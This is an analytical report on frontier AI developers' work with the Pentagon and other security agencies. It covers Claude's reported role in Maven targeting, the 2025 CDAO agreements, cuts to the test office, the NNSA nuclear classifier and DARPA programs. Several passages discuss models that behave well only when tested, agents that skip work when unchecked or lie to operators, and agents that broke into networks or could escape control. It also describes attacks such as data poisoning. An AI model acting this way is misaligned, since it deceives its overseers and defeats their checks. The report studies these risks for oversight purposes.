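News reports first connected Claude with a major operation after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Defense One (2026) notes reports that Pentagon leaders had planned the mission with Anthropic's tools. The better-documented case is the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Only hours before, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. US Central Command nevertheless used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios," according to a Wall Street Journal report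 quoted by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

Claude did this work inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and presents commanders with options. Senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck within 38 days.

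Those numbers describe Maven, and Claude was one part of it. Defense One warned against accounts that conflated the two. The reports, many based on unnamed officials, make it fairly clear that Claude was in the targeting system, but they contain almost nothing about what it contributed to any particular strike.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company did not know what part Claude had played: "We don't know exactly how these models were used." The Next Web quoted the interview in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Amodei called the strike terrible but said it had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought the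 principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been followed.

The Next Web objects that Amodei could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. The objection is right about what Anthropic itself could know. Amodei may have been relying on how Maven is supposed to work, or on what the Pentagon had told the company, but neither would confirm how the military had used the model.

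There is no good evidence that Claude caused the strike on the school. According to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the US at fault and that outdated targeting data may have been the reason. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A guest on Science Friday noted that officials also told the Times that AI was unlikely to be to blame.

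Even if the error began with bad data, Claude could still have contributed to it. If an old database listed the school as part of the naval compound, a model could have repeated the listing accurately and helped produce the error. A better model might have flagged that the entry was years old or conflicted with recent images. To determine whether Claude handled the entry, and how, an investigator would need the prompts, the answers and the system's logs, none of which Anthropic had.

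### Why a safety company would do this

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, February 2026) says that using AI to defend the United States and other democracies is of "existential importance." On this view, autocracies will use powerful AI for military purposes whatever Anthropic does, and democracies without it may lose. The statement also says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, Anthropic has acted on its position even when that reduced its revenue, so the position is not only a justification for taking the Pentagon's money.

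A second argument is that a supplier that studies how its models fail can tell a military customer what not to use them for. Anthropic did this in its negotiations, when Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that the company's proposed limits came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes." The company supported partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical, but said current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human.

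The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's two limits for about two years, which supports this argument. But Amodei also wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the limits had never been a barrier to the military's use of Claude, so they may have prevented very little. When the department did object to them, it had alternatives. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable," but that other vendors had never raised them.

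By October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that Claude had "already been replaced" without any operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Sankar sells the system, so he has a reason to say the switch caused no problems. Even so, a supplier has limited power to restrain a customer that can replace it within months.

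Critics think the work contradicts Anthropic's mission. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asks why a company that opposed lethal autonomous weapons let the military use Claude to attack Iran with them. This overstates the case, because Anthropic objected to weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved, and public accounts of Maven describe a system that recommends targets to people.

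A better criticism is that human approval can become a formality. According to The Next Web, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, warned that targeting could become so fast that human decisions would be little more than a "rubber stamp." Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, made a similar point at a Stanford workshop: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

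A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate alone doesn't prove that the reviews were careless, because many officers can review targets at the same time and planners may have prepared some of the list weeks earlier. But it does mean that the human check needs evidence behind it, since Anthropic's whole distinction depends on that check. Anthropic believed its models were too unreliable to choose targets alone, yet it had no way to tell whether the people reviewing their suggestions had time to catch the mistakes.

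### What came back to Anthropic

A safety team could in principle learn a lot from military deployment, because the tasks are difficult, mistakes have real consequences and adversaries are trying to deceive the system. Deployment might reveal failures that never appear in a laboratory.

Little of this could reach Anthropic under the Palantir arrangement. Anthropic did receive customer feedback, and according to the court's order, it "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers, outside the negotiations over usage limits. This feedback is of little use to a safety researcher. Users notice when a model refuses a request or misreads a dialect, but they are much less likely to notice that it skipped a third of the reports it claimed to have read. Feedback of this kind will improve reliability and reduce refusals, the changes Anthropic advertised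 in Claude Gov.

An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of its technology in a military operation while talking to a software vendor that supported the Pentagon. This may be the disputed conversation about the Maduro raid that Mathews describes. The executive may have been worried about whether Claude could do the task or whether the operation was right; the court found nothing in the government's record to show which. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but it still cited the comment among its reasons for declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This gives other suppliers a reason not to ask how the military uses their models, even when they only want to know if the models work.

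The Pentagon has an interest in keeping vendors out. Its main stated fear was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle, and the strongest answer to that fear was that Anthropic had no access at all. But the department could have helped with research without letting the company interfere in an operation. It could have sent Anthropic the risk scores after a delay, with the contents of the prompts removed, or let cleared Anthropic staff study failures on the classified network. The department might still have refused, since even a pattern of scores can reveal what a military is doing.

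The hire most clearly tied to this work is Ramasamy, whom Anthropic chose in early 2025 to lead its public sector business, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). That post is commercial, but building a special model also takes engineers who can train and evaluate models, and safety research needs the same skills. Anthropic says it put "considerable resources" into national security work, which is too vague to show whether any of those engineers would otherwise have been studying deception or control.

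The work required security clearances. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top secret facility clearance, and a company with cleared staff can do safety research that others cannot. But the clearest example of such research, a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions, came from Anthropic's work with the Department of Energy rather than the Palantir deal. Anthropic also did not need a good relationship with the Pentagon to cooperate with the government, and it continued to do so after the Pentagon blacklisted it. In April 2026, Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and later gave government partners access.

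In the February statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had offered to work directly with the department on research and development to make AI reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the department had not accepted. This would mainly have been mission reliability research, and some of Anthropic's critics would have hated its purpose. It might also have let Anthropic's researchers see directly how their models fail in military use, which they had not been able to do in two years of supplying Claude through contractors.

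## The July 2025 Pentagon agreements with four developers

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14, 2025, a month after a matching award to OpenAI. Each of the four companies received a prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling to develop what CDAO (2025) called "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas." Anthropic's agreement gave it a direct contract with the Pentagon, which it had lacked while it supplied Claude through Palantir. In an agentic workflow, the software carries out the steps of a task as well as planning them. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) explains that a chatbot can recommend a hotel for a vacation, while an agent can also book it with the traveler's credit card.

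The public knew little about the terms until September 2026, when Biddle reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents. The Intercept had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government blacked out much of the text, but the rest is the most direct evidence of what the Pentagon ordered from these companies, including any safety research.

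### What the companies agreed to do

The prototypes were supposed to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," which covers almost anything a military does. The official notices are no more specific. They refer to "warfighting and enterprise domains," where "enterprise" means the department's office work.

OpenAI emphasized getting health care to service members and their families, making sense of program and acquisition data, and "proactive cyber defense," all within its usage policies. Anthropic promised working prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data," meaning finished models given extra training on the department's own material. By March 2026, the Pentagon was using Anthropic's technology under this agreement to analyze imagery and other intelligence, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

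All four agreements also have an information-sharing provision. The Pentagon could give the companies benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and would comment on the Pentagon's AI adoption strategy. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which officials act out a crisis, and Google would lead several seminars on "responsible AI."

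The Pentagon hoped that this exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models." For example, an intelligence unit might want an agent to sort overnight reports by priority. It could give the company a few thousand old reports marked with their correct priority. The company could run its model on them, find that it misjudges reports full of naval abbreviations, retrain it and test it again. The company would learn far more from this than Anthropic had learned through Palantir, when the only feedback government customers gave it on Claude's performance was praise.

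Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told Biddle that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing." The released text supports her description of close collaboration better than her description of what the systems are for. It lists intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems" as areas for refinement. Autonomous systems may well include weapons, but they could also include supply drones, and none of the deliverables Biddle quotes is a weapon.

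### Which deliverables count as safety research

Most of the items are easy to classify. The table includes what the Pentagon was to give the companies, because information can help a safety team as much as money can.

| Item | Closest category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype agents for military and office tasks | Product work | The Pentagon gets new tools |
| Briefings on model performance and future trends | Product work | They help a customer decide what to adopt |
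| Comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy | Product work | They help the customer adopt AI faster and more widely |
| Benchmark datasets for military uses | Mission reliability | They measure whether a model gets military tasks right |
| Refinement of models for intelligence, cybersecurity and autonomous systems | Mission reliability | It raises performance on those tasks |
| Seminars on "responsible AI" | Mission reliability | They teach people to use existing models with care |
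| Tabletop exercises | Depends on the scenario | A runaway cyber agent would concern control; a supply shortage would not |
| "Risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" | Partly catastrophe-relevant | They could warn of dangerous abilities in coming models |
| Pentagon briefings on threats | Possibly catastrophe-relevant | They could affect whether a company releases a model |
| "Minimal refusal rates" in a disputed OpenAI document | Obedience | OpenAI and the Pentagon say the final contract omits it |

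Risk forecasting is the work most plausibly relevant to catastrophic risk. Anthropic described it as working with defense experts to "anticipate and mitigate potential adversarial uses of AI," which concerns misuse by enemies. The contract refers more broadly to risks from "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features," so a forecast could also cover models that escape control. A warning that next year's models will be able to break into a certain kind of network would give defenders time to prepare. But forecasts mostly consist of what the company's researchers already know. They would add to safety research only if they led someone to run a new experiment or build a new safeguard, and there is no public sign that they did.

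The threat briefings have received less attention and might be more useful. Under the agreements, they are meant partly to inform the "development / release of technologies." A company deciding whether to release a model with strong biology skills would want to know which groups are trying to make a biological weapon and where they are stuck. Intelligence agencies may know this, but a developer usually can't find it out lawfully. However, the provision lists the briefings only as something the Pentagon could share, and nobody has reported a case in which one changed a release.

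Benchmarks can also affect how readily a model obeys. If a dataset asks for the weak points of an enemy radar and the grader counts a refusal as a wrong answer, a company that trains its model to score well will also train it to refuse less, even if the Pentagon never asks for that. How the graders treat refusals is not public, so it is unclear whether the datasets have this effect.

None of the deliverables Biddle describes is research on interpretability, tests for deception or reliable shutdown. Five months after the July awards, Rosenblatt and Berg were still asking for contracts to require such work. The CDAO was aware of the need for oversight tools. From May 1, 2025, it invited vendors to send five-minute video pitches for frontier AI products. Tradewinds' *FRONTIER AI STRATEGIC FOCUS AREA* lists "test harnesses" (software that runs a model through tests automatically), guardrails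 on model inputs and outputs, and monitoring tools among the wanted items. A good monitor could help catch a deceptive model, so that call was closer to control research than anything in the released deliverables. However, nothing connects it to the four awards, and the office may have expected to buy its safeguards from other companies.

The Pentagon may have ordered control research that the redactions hide from the public. As the project went on, the Pentagon added deliverables, and the government removed their descriptions on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In the February 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement, the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" is still visible, but Biddle found that the government had blacked out everything under it. Testing could mean checking whether a model reads a map correctly or whether it lies to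 its operator.

The Pentagon seems unlikely to have ordered much research on controlling models. Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and had good reason to advertise such work. Its announcement mentioned risk forecasting and said in general terms that it builds systems to be "reliable, interpretable, and steerable," but it listed no research on controlling models among the work it would do for the Pentagon. Anthropic might have had to keep the methods secret, but it could probably have disclosed that the research existed, as it did with the forecasting.

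### What the money could pay for

When the government signed these agreements, it had committed about 1% of the $200 million that news coverage usually reported for each. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) records $1,999,998 for each of the three July awards. It lists the third recipient as AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, which must be xAI's contracting entity if the notices match the CDAO's announcement. OpenAI's award a month earlier included the same amount. The notices gave July 2026 as the expected completion date, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years and OpenAI's was later extended to two years, so the table spreads the money over two years.

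| | One company | All four |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling over two years | $200 million | $800 million |
| Average per year at the ceiling | $100 million | $400 million |
| Committed at signing | $1,999,998 | About $8 million |
| Average per year of that commitment | About $1 million | About $4 million |

The gap had barely narrowed by March 31, 2026, when HigherGov, a service that tracks federal contracts, listed OpenAI's total at $1,999,999. The recorded commitment had risen by one dollar, even though the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and amended it to cover classified networks. The July 14 notices also include $9,972,000 that the Army committed to a contractor for renovating buildings, more than the three AI companies received that day combined.

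OpenAI had $10 billion in annualized revenue in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense. The full ceiling, $100 million a year, would have added about 1% to that. The $2 million actually committed, spread over two years, would have added 0.01%. OpenAI's revenue has grown since then, so the share is probably smaller now. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, and even the ceiling would be less than 0.1% of it. Anthropic and xAI were smaller than OpenAI in 2025, so the ceiling would have been a larger share of their revenue. But Anthropic says it gave up more revenue than the ceiling when it cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

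The developers do not regularly publish what they spend on safety research, so the value of the agreements cannot be compared with their safety budgets, which would be the most useful comparison. Staffing costs and grant sizes give a rough sense of scale. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year in pay and overhead, which may be low for a frontier developer, $1 million a year would employ two people, with nothing left for computing power, and $100 million would employ 200. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people left when the company disbanded it. Grants from the UK's Alignment Project average £450,000, so one company's $2 million would cover about three of them.

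A single agreement paid up to its ceiling could have financed a large safety team with substantial computing power, but the recorded amount could pay for some demonstrations, a few briefings and part of an engineering team. That amount could not have sustained a control research program at any of these companies, and losing it would not have forced such a program to close.

The agreements may have cost the companies money. They are "fixed amount" awards, according to the official notices, so the payment doesn't rise with the company's expenses. Building prototypes for the whole military, running exercises and briefing officials in classified settings would probably take more than $1 million worth of staff time a year. This is an inference from the list of tasks, since the award records show no contribution from the companies. If it is right, the companies supplied more staff time than the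 agreements paid for, and risk forecasting would naturally involve the people who study dangerous capabilities. A monthly commitment might affect their research, though a workshop twice a year hardly would. There is no public record of who did the work or for how long.

One reason for a company to accept such terms was the chance of receiving the other $198 million. Breaking Defense noted at the time that the full amount depended on the CDAO exercising all its options. After the January 2026 strategy tied later funding to usage and mission impact, a company hoping for the rest had a reason to improve whatever raised those two measures. Another reason was the chance to win other government business. xAI and OpenAI both used their awards to launch "For Government" units, and sales through those units or through cloud providers would not appear in the records of these agreements. Nextgov's *The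 US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes one later product, for which an OpenAI official suggested uses such as drafting transportation requirements and reconciling supply updates.

Expected revenue is therefore a more plausible influence on research than revenue received, but it is much harder to measure. If a research director moves three people to a defense product because of a contract that might come next year, the move does not appear in a spending record.

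### Testing before and after the awards

A reporter asked the CDAO what it had done before the awards to establish that the models could be trusted. An official replied in writing that the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks of frontier AI models" as part of the prototyping and that it was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle." The official would not answer follow-up questions, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

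That answer has a reasonable defense. People build prototypes partly to find out whether they work, and a buyer that demanded full testing first could never try anything. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accepts that some experimental contracts may not need a risk assessment. But Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that these awards did, because the Pentagon had announced them as a way to address "critical national security challenges." Trying out a model can itself do damage. If a company fine-tunes a model on military data, for example, an outsider who can query the model may be able to extract some of that data.

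Khlaaf also pointed to xAI's chatbot Grok, which had recently praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." Khlaaf blamed xAI's change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The worry was that a company could change how a military system behaves by editing a few lines. Despite this worry, the Pentagon signed with xAI in 2025. It later made almost the same complaint about Anthropic, arguing that the company might alter Claude during a battle.

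Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI center after Project Maven, was more sympathetic to the project but still thought the office had failed to answer an easy question. He told DefenseScoop that the office could have said, without revealing anything sensitive, that it would work closely with the companies on test and evaluation. He wanted the government to have the companies' own test results and also be able to run tests independently.

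That ability depends partly on access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Government researchers would need the weights to study what happens inside the model. Otherwise they can only send it prompts and read the answers, which is a poor way to detect a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. It has good security reasons, since anyone who stole them could run the model with its safeguards removed. It cited as reassurance an international certification for AI management and leaderboards on which Claude did well at resisting manipulation and avoiding false statements. Those results are relevant to a military user, but none came from a military task. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond.

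The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models before public release, under partnerships that OpenAI and Anthropic first entered in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported similar agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft in May 2026, ten months after the Pentagon awards. CAISI's work is closer to catastrophe-relevant research than most of what the Pentagon ordered, and the companies take part without a defense contract. But CAISI concentrates on model capabilities and security, so the Pentagon would have to test for itself whether a particular agent can be trusted to sort a particular unit's intelligence.

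### The cuts to the test office

The Pentagon had just reduced its capacity for independent testing. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. On May 27, 2025, less than three weeks before OpenAI's agreement began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He also ended the office's contractor support and put the total savings at more than $300 million a year.

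The size of this cut, which people often describe as half the office, depends on what they count. A defense official told Military Times (2025) that the office had 94 staff before the order, which makes the cut slightly more than half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted authorized civilian posts. The figures in its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January, about half the May total. A letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites the same audit for a steeper drop, from 126 posts to 30.

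The office had 265 programs on its oversight list in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs outside their expertise. They also lost access to the central store of test data for about two months because an outside contractor ran it. GAO concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight," as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

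The staff cuts probably mattered less for the four AI agreements than critics implied in 2025, at least at first. The office's oversight list consists of weapon programs, and a prototype that drafts staff documents might never have been on it. GAO also raised the concern that the military services may be using rapid prototyping to avoid operational testing, a problem that existed even when the office was fully staffed. The cuts would matter more once a model became part of a system the office oversees, such as one that recommends targets. The cyber assessment program, which may have the most relevant skills, fell from 10 authorized posts to 5 and then recovered to 9.

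Even at full strength, an operational test office mostly looks for reliability failures by testing whether a system works in mud, under jamming or with tired operators. Its testers might discover that an agent skips reports, but they have no established method for discovering that it skips them only when nobody is checking. Restoring the office would therefore help with reliability more than with control, unless it also hired people who study deceptive models.

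The budget figures are some evidence of the department's priorities. If Hegseth's estimate is right, the department expected to save about 75 times as much each year by shrinking its test office as it had committed per year to all four developers. The estimate may be wrong. The members of Congress wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had given no analysis to justify the reorganization. By the end of July, the department had also removed the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Those reports were one of the few places where outsiders could have read about the failures of an AI-based weapon.

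### Whether developers should forecast their own risks

With less testing of its own, the Pentagon relied more on what the companies told it. The agreements' justification for this, according to the text Biddle obtained, is that frontier AI companies are skilled at forecasting risks and can see which advances are coming next, so they can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the dangers.

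A developer sees its next model months before anyone else. It knows what the model can do in early tests, which safeguards failed, and how much better the following version is likely to be. If the Pentagon waited for public releases, it would learn about a new cyberattack ability at the same time as its adversaries.

In Biddle's report on the contract documents, Khlaaf objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it forecasts the risks of its own products. Khlaaf called it a "subversion of democratic processes" for AI labs to take over risk decisions with "life-or-death consequences," and wanted independent assessors to make these judgments. In Khlaaf's view, the labs' forecasts so far offered little evidence and emphasized risks that benefit the labs, such as an arms race or speculative threats to humanity's existence. Khlaaf also doubted that the companies were fit to design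 guardrails, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing.

Those break-ins support both sides. They show that the developers could not reliably contain their own agents, which is a reason to doubt their assurances. But the public learned about the break-ins because the developers disclosed them. An agent breaking into a network is also an example of the loss of control that Khlaaf groups with science fiction, so a warning about it a year earlier would have been correct.

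The companies still have a conflict of interest, and it is strongest when the problem to disclose is an ordinary failure. A company gains little by telling a customer that its agent invents sources in one report out of fifty. It may gain a lot by warning that China will soon have better agents, because the customer would naturally respond by buying more agents. The two statements could both be true, but the company would have a reason to emphasize the second. The companies were also advising the Pentagon on its AI adoption strategy, so they could turn a forecast into a recommendation to the office that paid them.

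That office had its own reasons to welcome such a recommendation. In June 2025 the CDAO had unfilled senior posts, and there were rumors that the department might cut it or merge it with another office. Breaking Defense (2025) observed that managing a major contract would help the CDAO survive. A seller and a buyer who both benefit from wider adoption have little reason to question a forecast that favors it.

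Khlaaf's remedy is partly compatible with the contracts' rationale. Outside assessors can't forecast the risks of a model they have never seen, so developers have to supply the information. Others can still judge it, as outside auditors check the accounts that public companies prepare. The Pentagon could have required forecasts specific enough to score later, such as the date by which a model would complete a given cyberattack unaided, and paid someone without a stake in AI sales to score them. Biddle describes no such requirement in the released text.

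## Safety research done with defense and nuclear agencies

The released parts of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements include no research on controlling AI models, but developers have worked on catastrophic risk with security agencies under other arrangements. The best example is a filter that detects when someone asks a chatbot for help with nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads.

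### The nuclear classifier

A company can't screen for dangerous details that are kept secret from it. It can't block all nuclear topics without turning away engineering students, because reactors and weapons rely on the same physics. It also can't ask the model for a weapon design and grade the answer, because its staff are not supposed to know the correct design.

Anthropic said it went to the NNSA in April 2024 because of this secrecy. For a year, NNSA staff worked in a secure environment to test what dangerous information they could get from Claude. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read, so the company could use the experts' judgment without all the secrets behind it.

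Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores, Anthropic revised the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

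In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were about weapons. The only errors were missed weapons prompts, which made up 5.2% of the weapons prompts and 3.8% of all prompts (3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 0.73).

A set of 300 prompts would therefore have contained only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80. In real traffic, nearly everyone who mentions nuclear physics has an innocent reason, and a 3% rate would produce 300 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless conversations. The test is good evidence that the classifier recognizes weapons questions like those in the set, but weak evidence about how often it raises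 false alarms.

False alarms appeared once Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. Those testers were probably easier to catch than a patient expert who splits a request into dull technical questions.

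Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers. On a later page about its work with the Energy Department, Anthropic lists the classifier among past projects. There seems to be no public information from 2026 on how much traffic it covers or whether it is still running. It is also unclear whether another developer has copied it.

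### Whether the classifier needed a defense contract

Anthropic did not say who paid for the work. The NNSA contributed experts and Anthropic contributed engineers, and neither may have paid the other. Money was probably not the main constraint. Anthropic could have hired more engineers on its own, but only people with access to weapons secrets could write the list of warning signs it needed.

The dates also weaken the case for crediting the Pentagon with the project. Anthropic began working with the NNSA seven months before it announced the Palantir deal and 15 months before it signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, so neither contract can have been necessary to start that work.

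The classifier is arguably still connected to military business. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the original partnership as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. The NNSA's testing may therefore have served future government sales as well as public safety. An agency may also be more willing to share sensitive knowledge with a company that wants to be its supplier, so a developer that refused all national security work might never have received the list.

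But that is an argument for working with security agencies in general. Anthropic's relationship with the Energy Department outlasted its relationship with the Pentagon. In October 2026, seven months after Anthropic sued the Pentagon, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) listed Anthropic among the companies contributing to a consortium for the Energy Department's program to speed up science with AI. OpenAI and Google also contributed.

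The same method may not work as well for other weapons, because it depends on the government knowing something important that a company cannot lawfully find out. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in published papers, so a developer can hire biologists to build a filter.

The classifier also guards only against misuse by people, by detecting users who ask about weapons. It would not detect an agent that copied itself to another server or lied about its work, and the NNSA's knowledge of warheads would not help detect such behavior.

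### The AI Cyber Challenge

Developers also worked with DARPA on its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, and it is clear who paid for what. The contest was probably the DARPA work that OpenAI cited to explain its 2024 policy change. Teams had to build systems that use language models to find and repair security flaws without human help. The targets were real open-source projects written in C and Java, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest.

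DARPA planted flaws in the code so it would know how many there were to find. For the final, it gave seven teams 54 million lines of code and four hours of cloud computing time each, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The table combines results from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | 5 | 28 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 70 (77%) |
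| Planted flaws patched | 15 | 43 (61%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The two rounds used different code and only the best teams reached the second, so the gain is not a reliable measure of progress. The final results were still impressive for their time, with patches taking 45 minutes on average and each successful task costing about $152 in computing and model fees. The systems were weaker on real flaws in C, the language of much operating-system code. They found six and patched none, whereas in Java they found 12 and patched 11.

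DARPA promised $29.5 million in prizes over the whole AI Cyber Challenge. The $4 million top prize in the final went to a team from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities (DARPA, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in model credits, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The three developers therefore contributed about $1 million in credits, and the prize money went to others. Although credits cost a developer less than their face value and the contest gave its models good publicity, the contest did not use defense money to pay for a safety team at a frontier developer.

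The results were public, which is unusual for military research. Teams had to release their systems openly to collect their prizes, and DARPA released four of the seven finalists' systems at the event. DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important open-source software, and tracked how the teams worked with its maintainers. By the time this effort ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 more flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

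This work matters for catastrophic risk because it makes targets harder to attack. When a hospital or a water company installs a patch, a criminal with a capable model or an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control has one less way in. The same tools can help an attacker find flaws first, so the benefit depends on maintainers installing the patches quickly.

DARPA scored the flaws and patches in the contest but did not test whether anyone could control the models themselves. A team could have won with a model that deceives its users in other settings, as long as its patches worked.

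### Research on guarantees and battlefield attacks

DARPA also funds research on AI assurance, the work of gathering evidence that a system will behave as its users expect. One program, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ), looks for mathematical guarantees about generative AI. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, its manager, Shafto, describes the problem as a near-total reliance on tests, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment."

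Researchers in DARPA's AIQ program want a theory that can take a model that answers 80% of a set of logic problems correctly and predict its score on problems nobody has tried yet. The call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), sets a target of coming within 5% of the actual result. Researchers then move from single problems to whole classes of problems, and finally try to predict which model design will do best on a given class. The program has two 18-month phases, with a planned start in January 2025.

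A theory like that would be very useful for mission reliability, because an officer could know in advance that a model will do badly on a certain kind of report. It would be less useful against a model that behaves well only when someone is checking, because the researchers confirm their predictions by running more tests. A model that recognizes tests could pass both sets, and the theory would look correct.

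AIQ also does not depend on the frontier developers. DARPA asked for evaluations on openly available models such as Meta's Llama and Microsoft's phi-2. This suits mathematicians who want to inspect a model, but it leaves out the most capable systems. Kitware, one of the program's contractors, says in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* that it leads testing and is building a toolkit to apply other teams' theories.

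Another program, DARPA's *SABER*, addresses enemy attacks on military AI. DARPA wants a red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses, to test self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could field within one to three years. An attacker might corrupt the data that a drone learns from, or put a printed pattern on a truck that causes the drone to misidentify the truck. Researchers had shown that such attacks work under controlled conditions, but not under conditions like those on a battlefield.

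In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA excluded language models and other generative AI from the program in favor of smaller models that classify what a sensor detects. It wanted to assess vulnerabilities but was "not interested in defense" against them. It said the budget was limited but gave no figure. Participants in the field tests need secret clearances, and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

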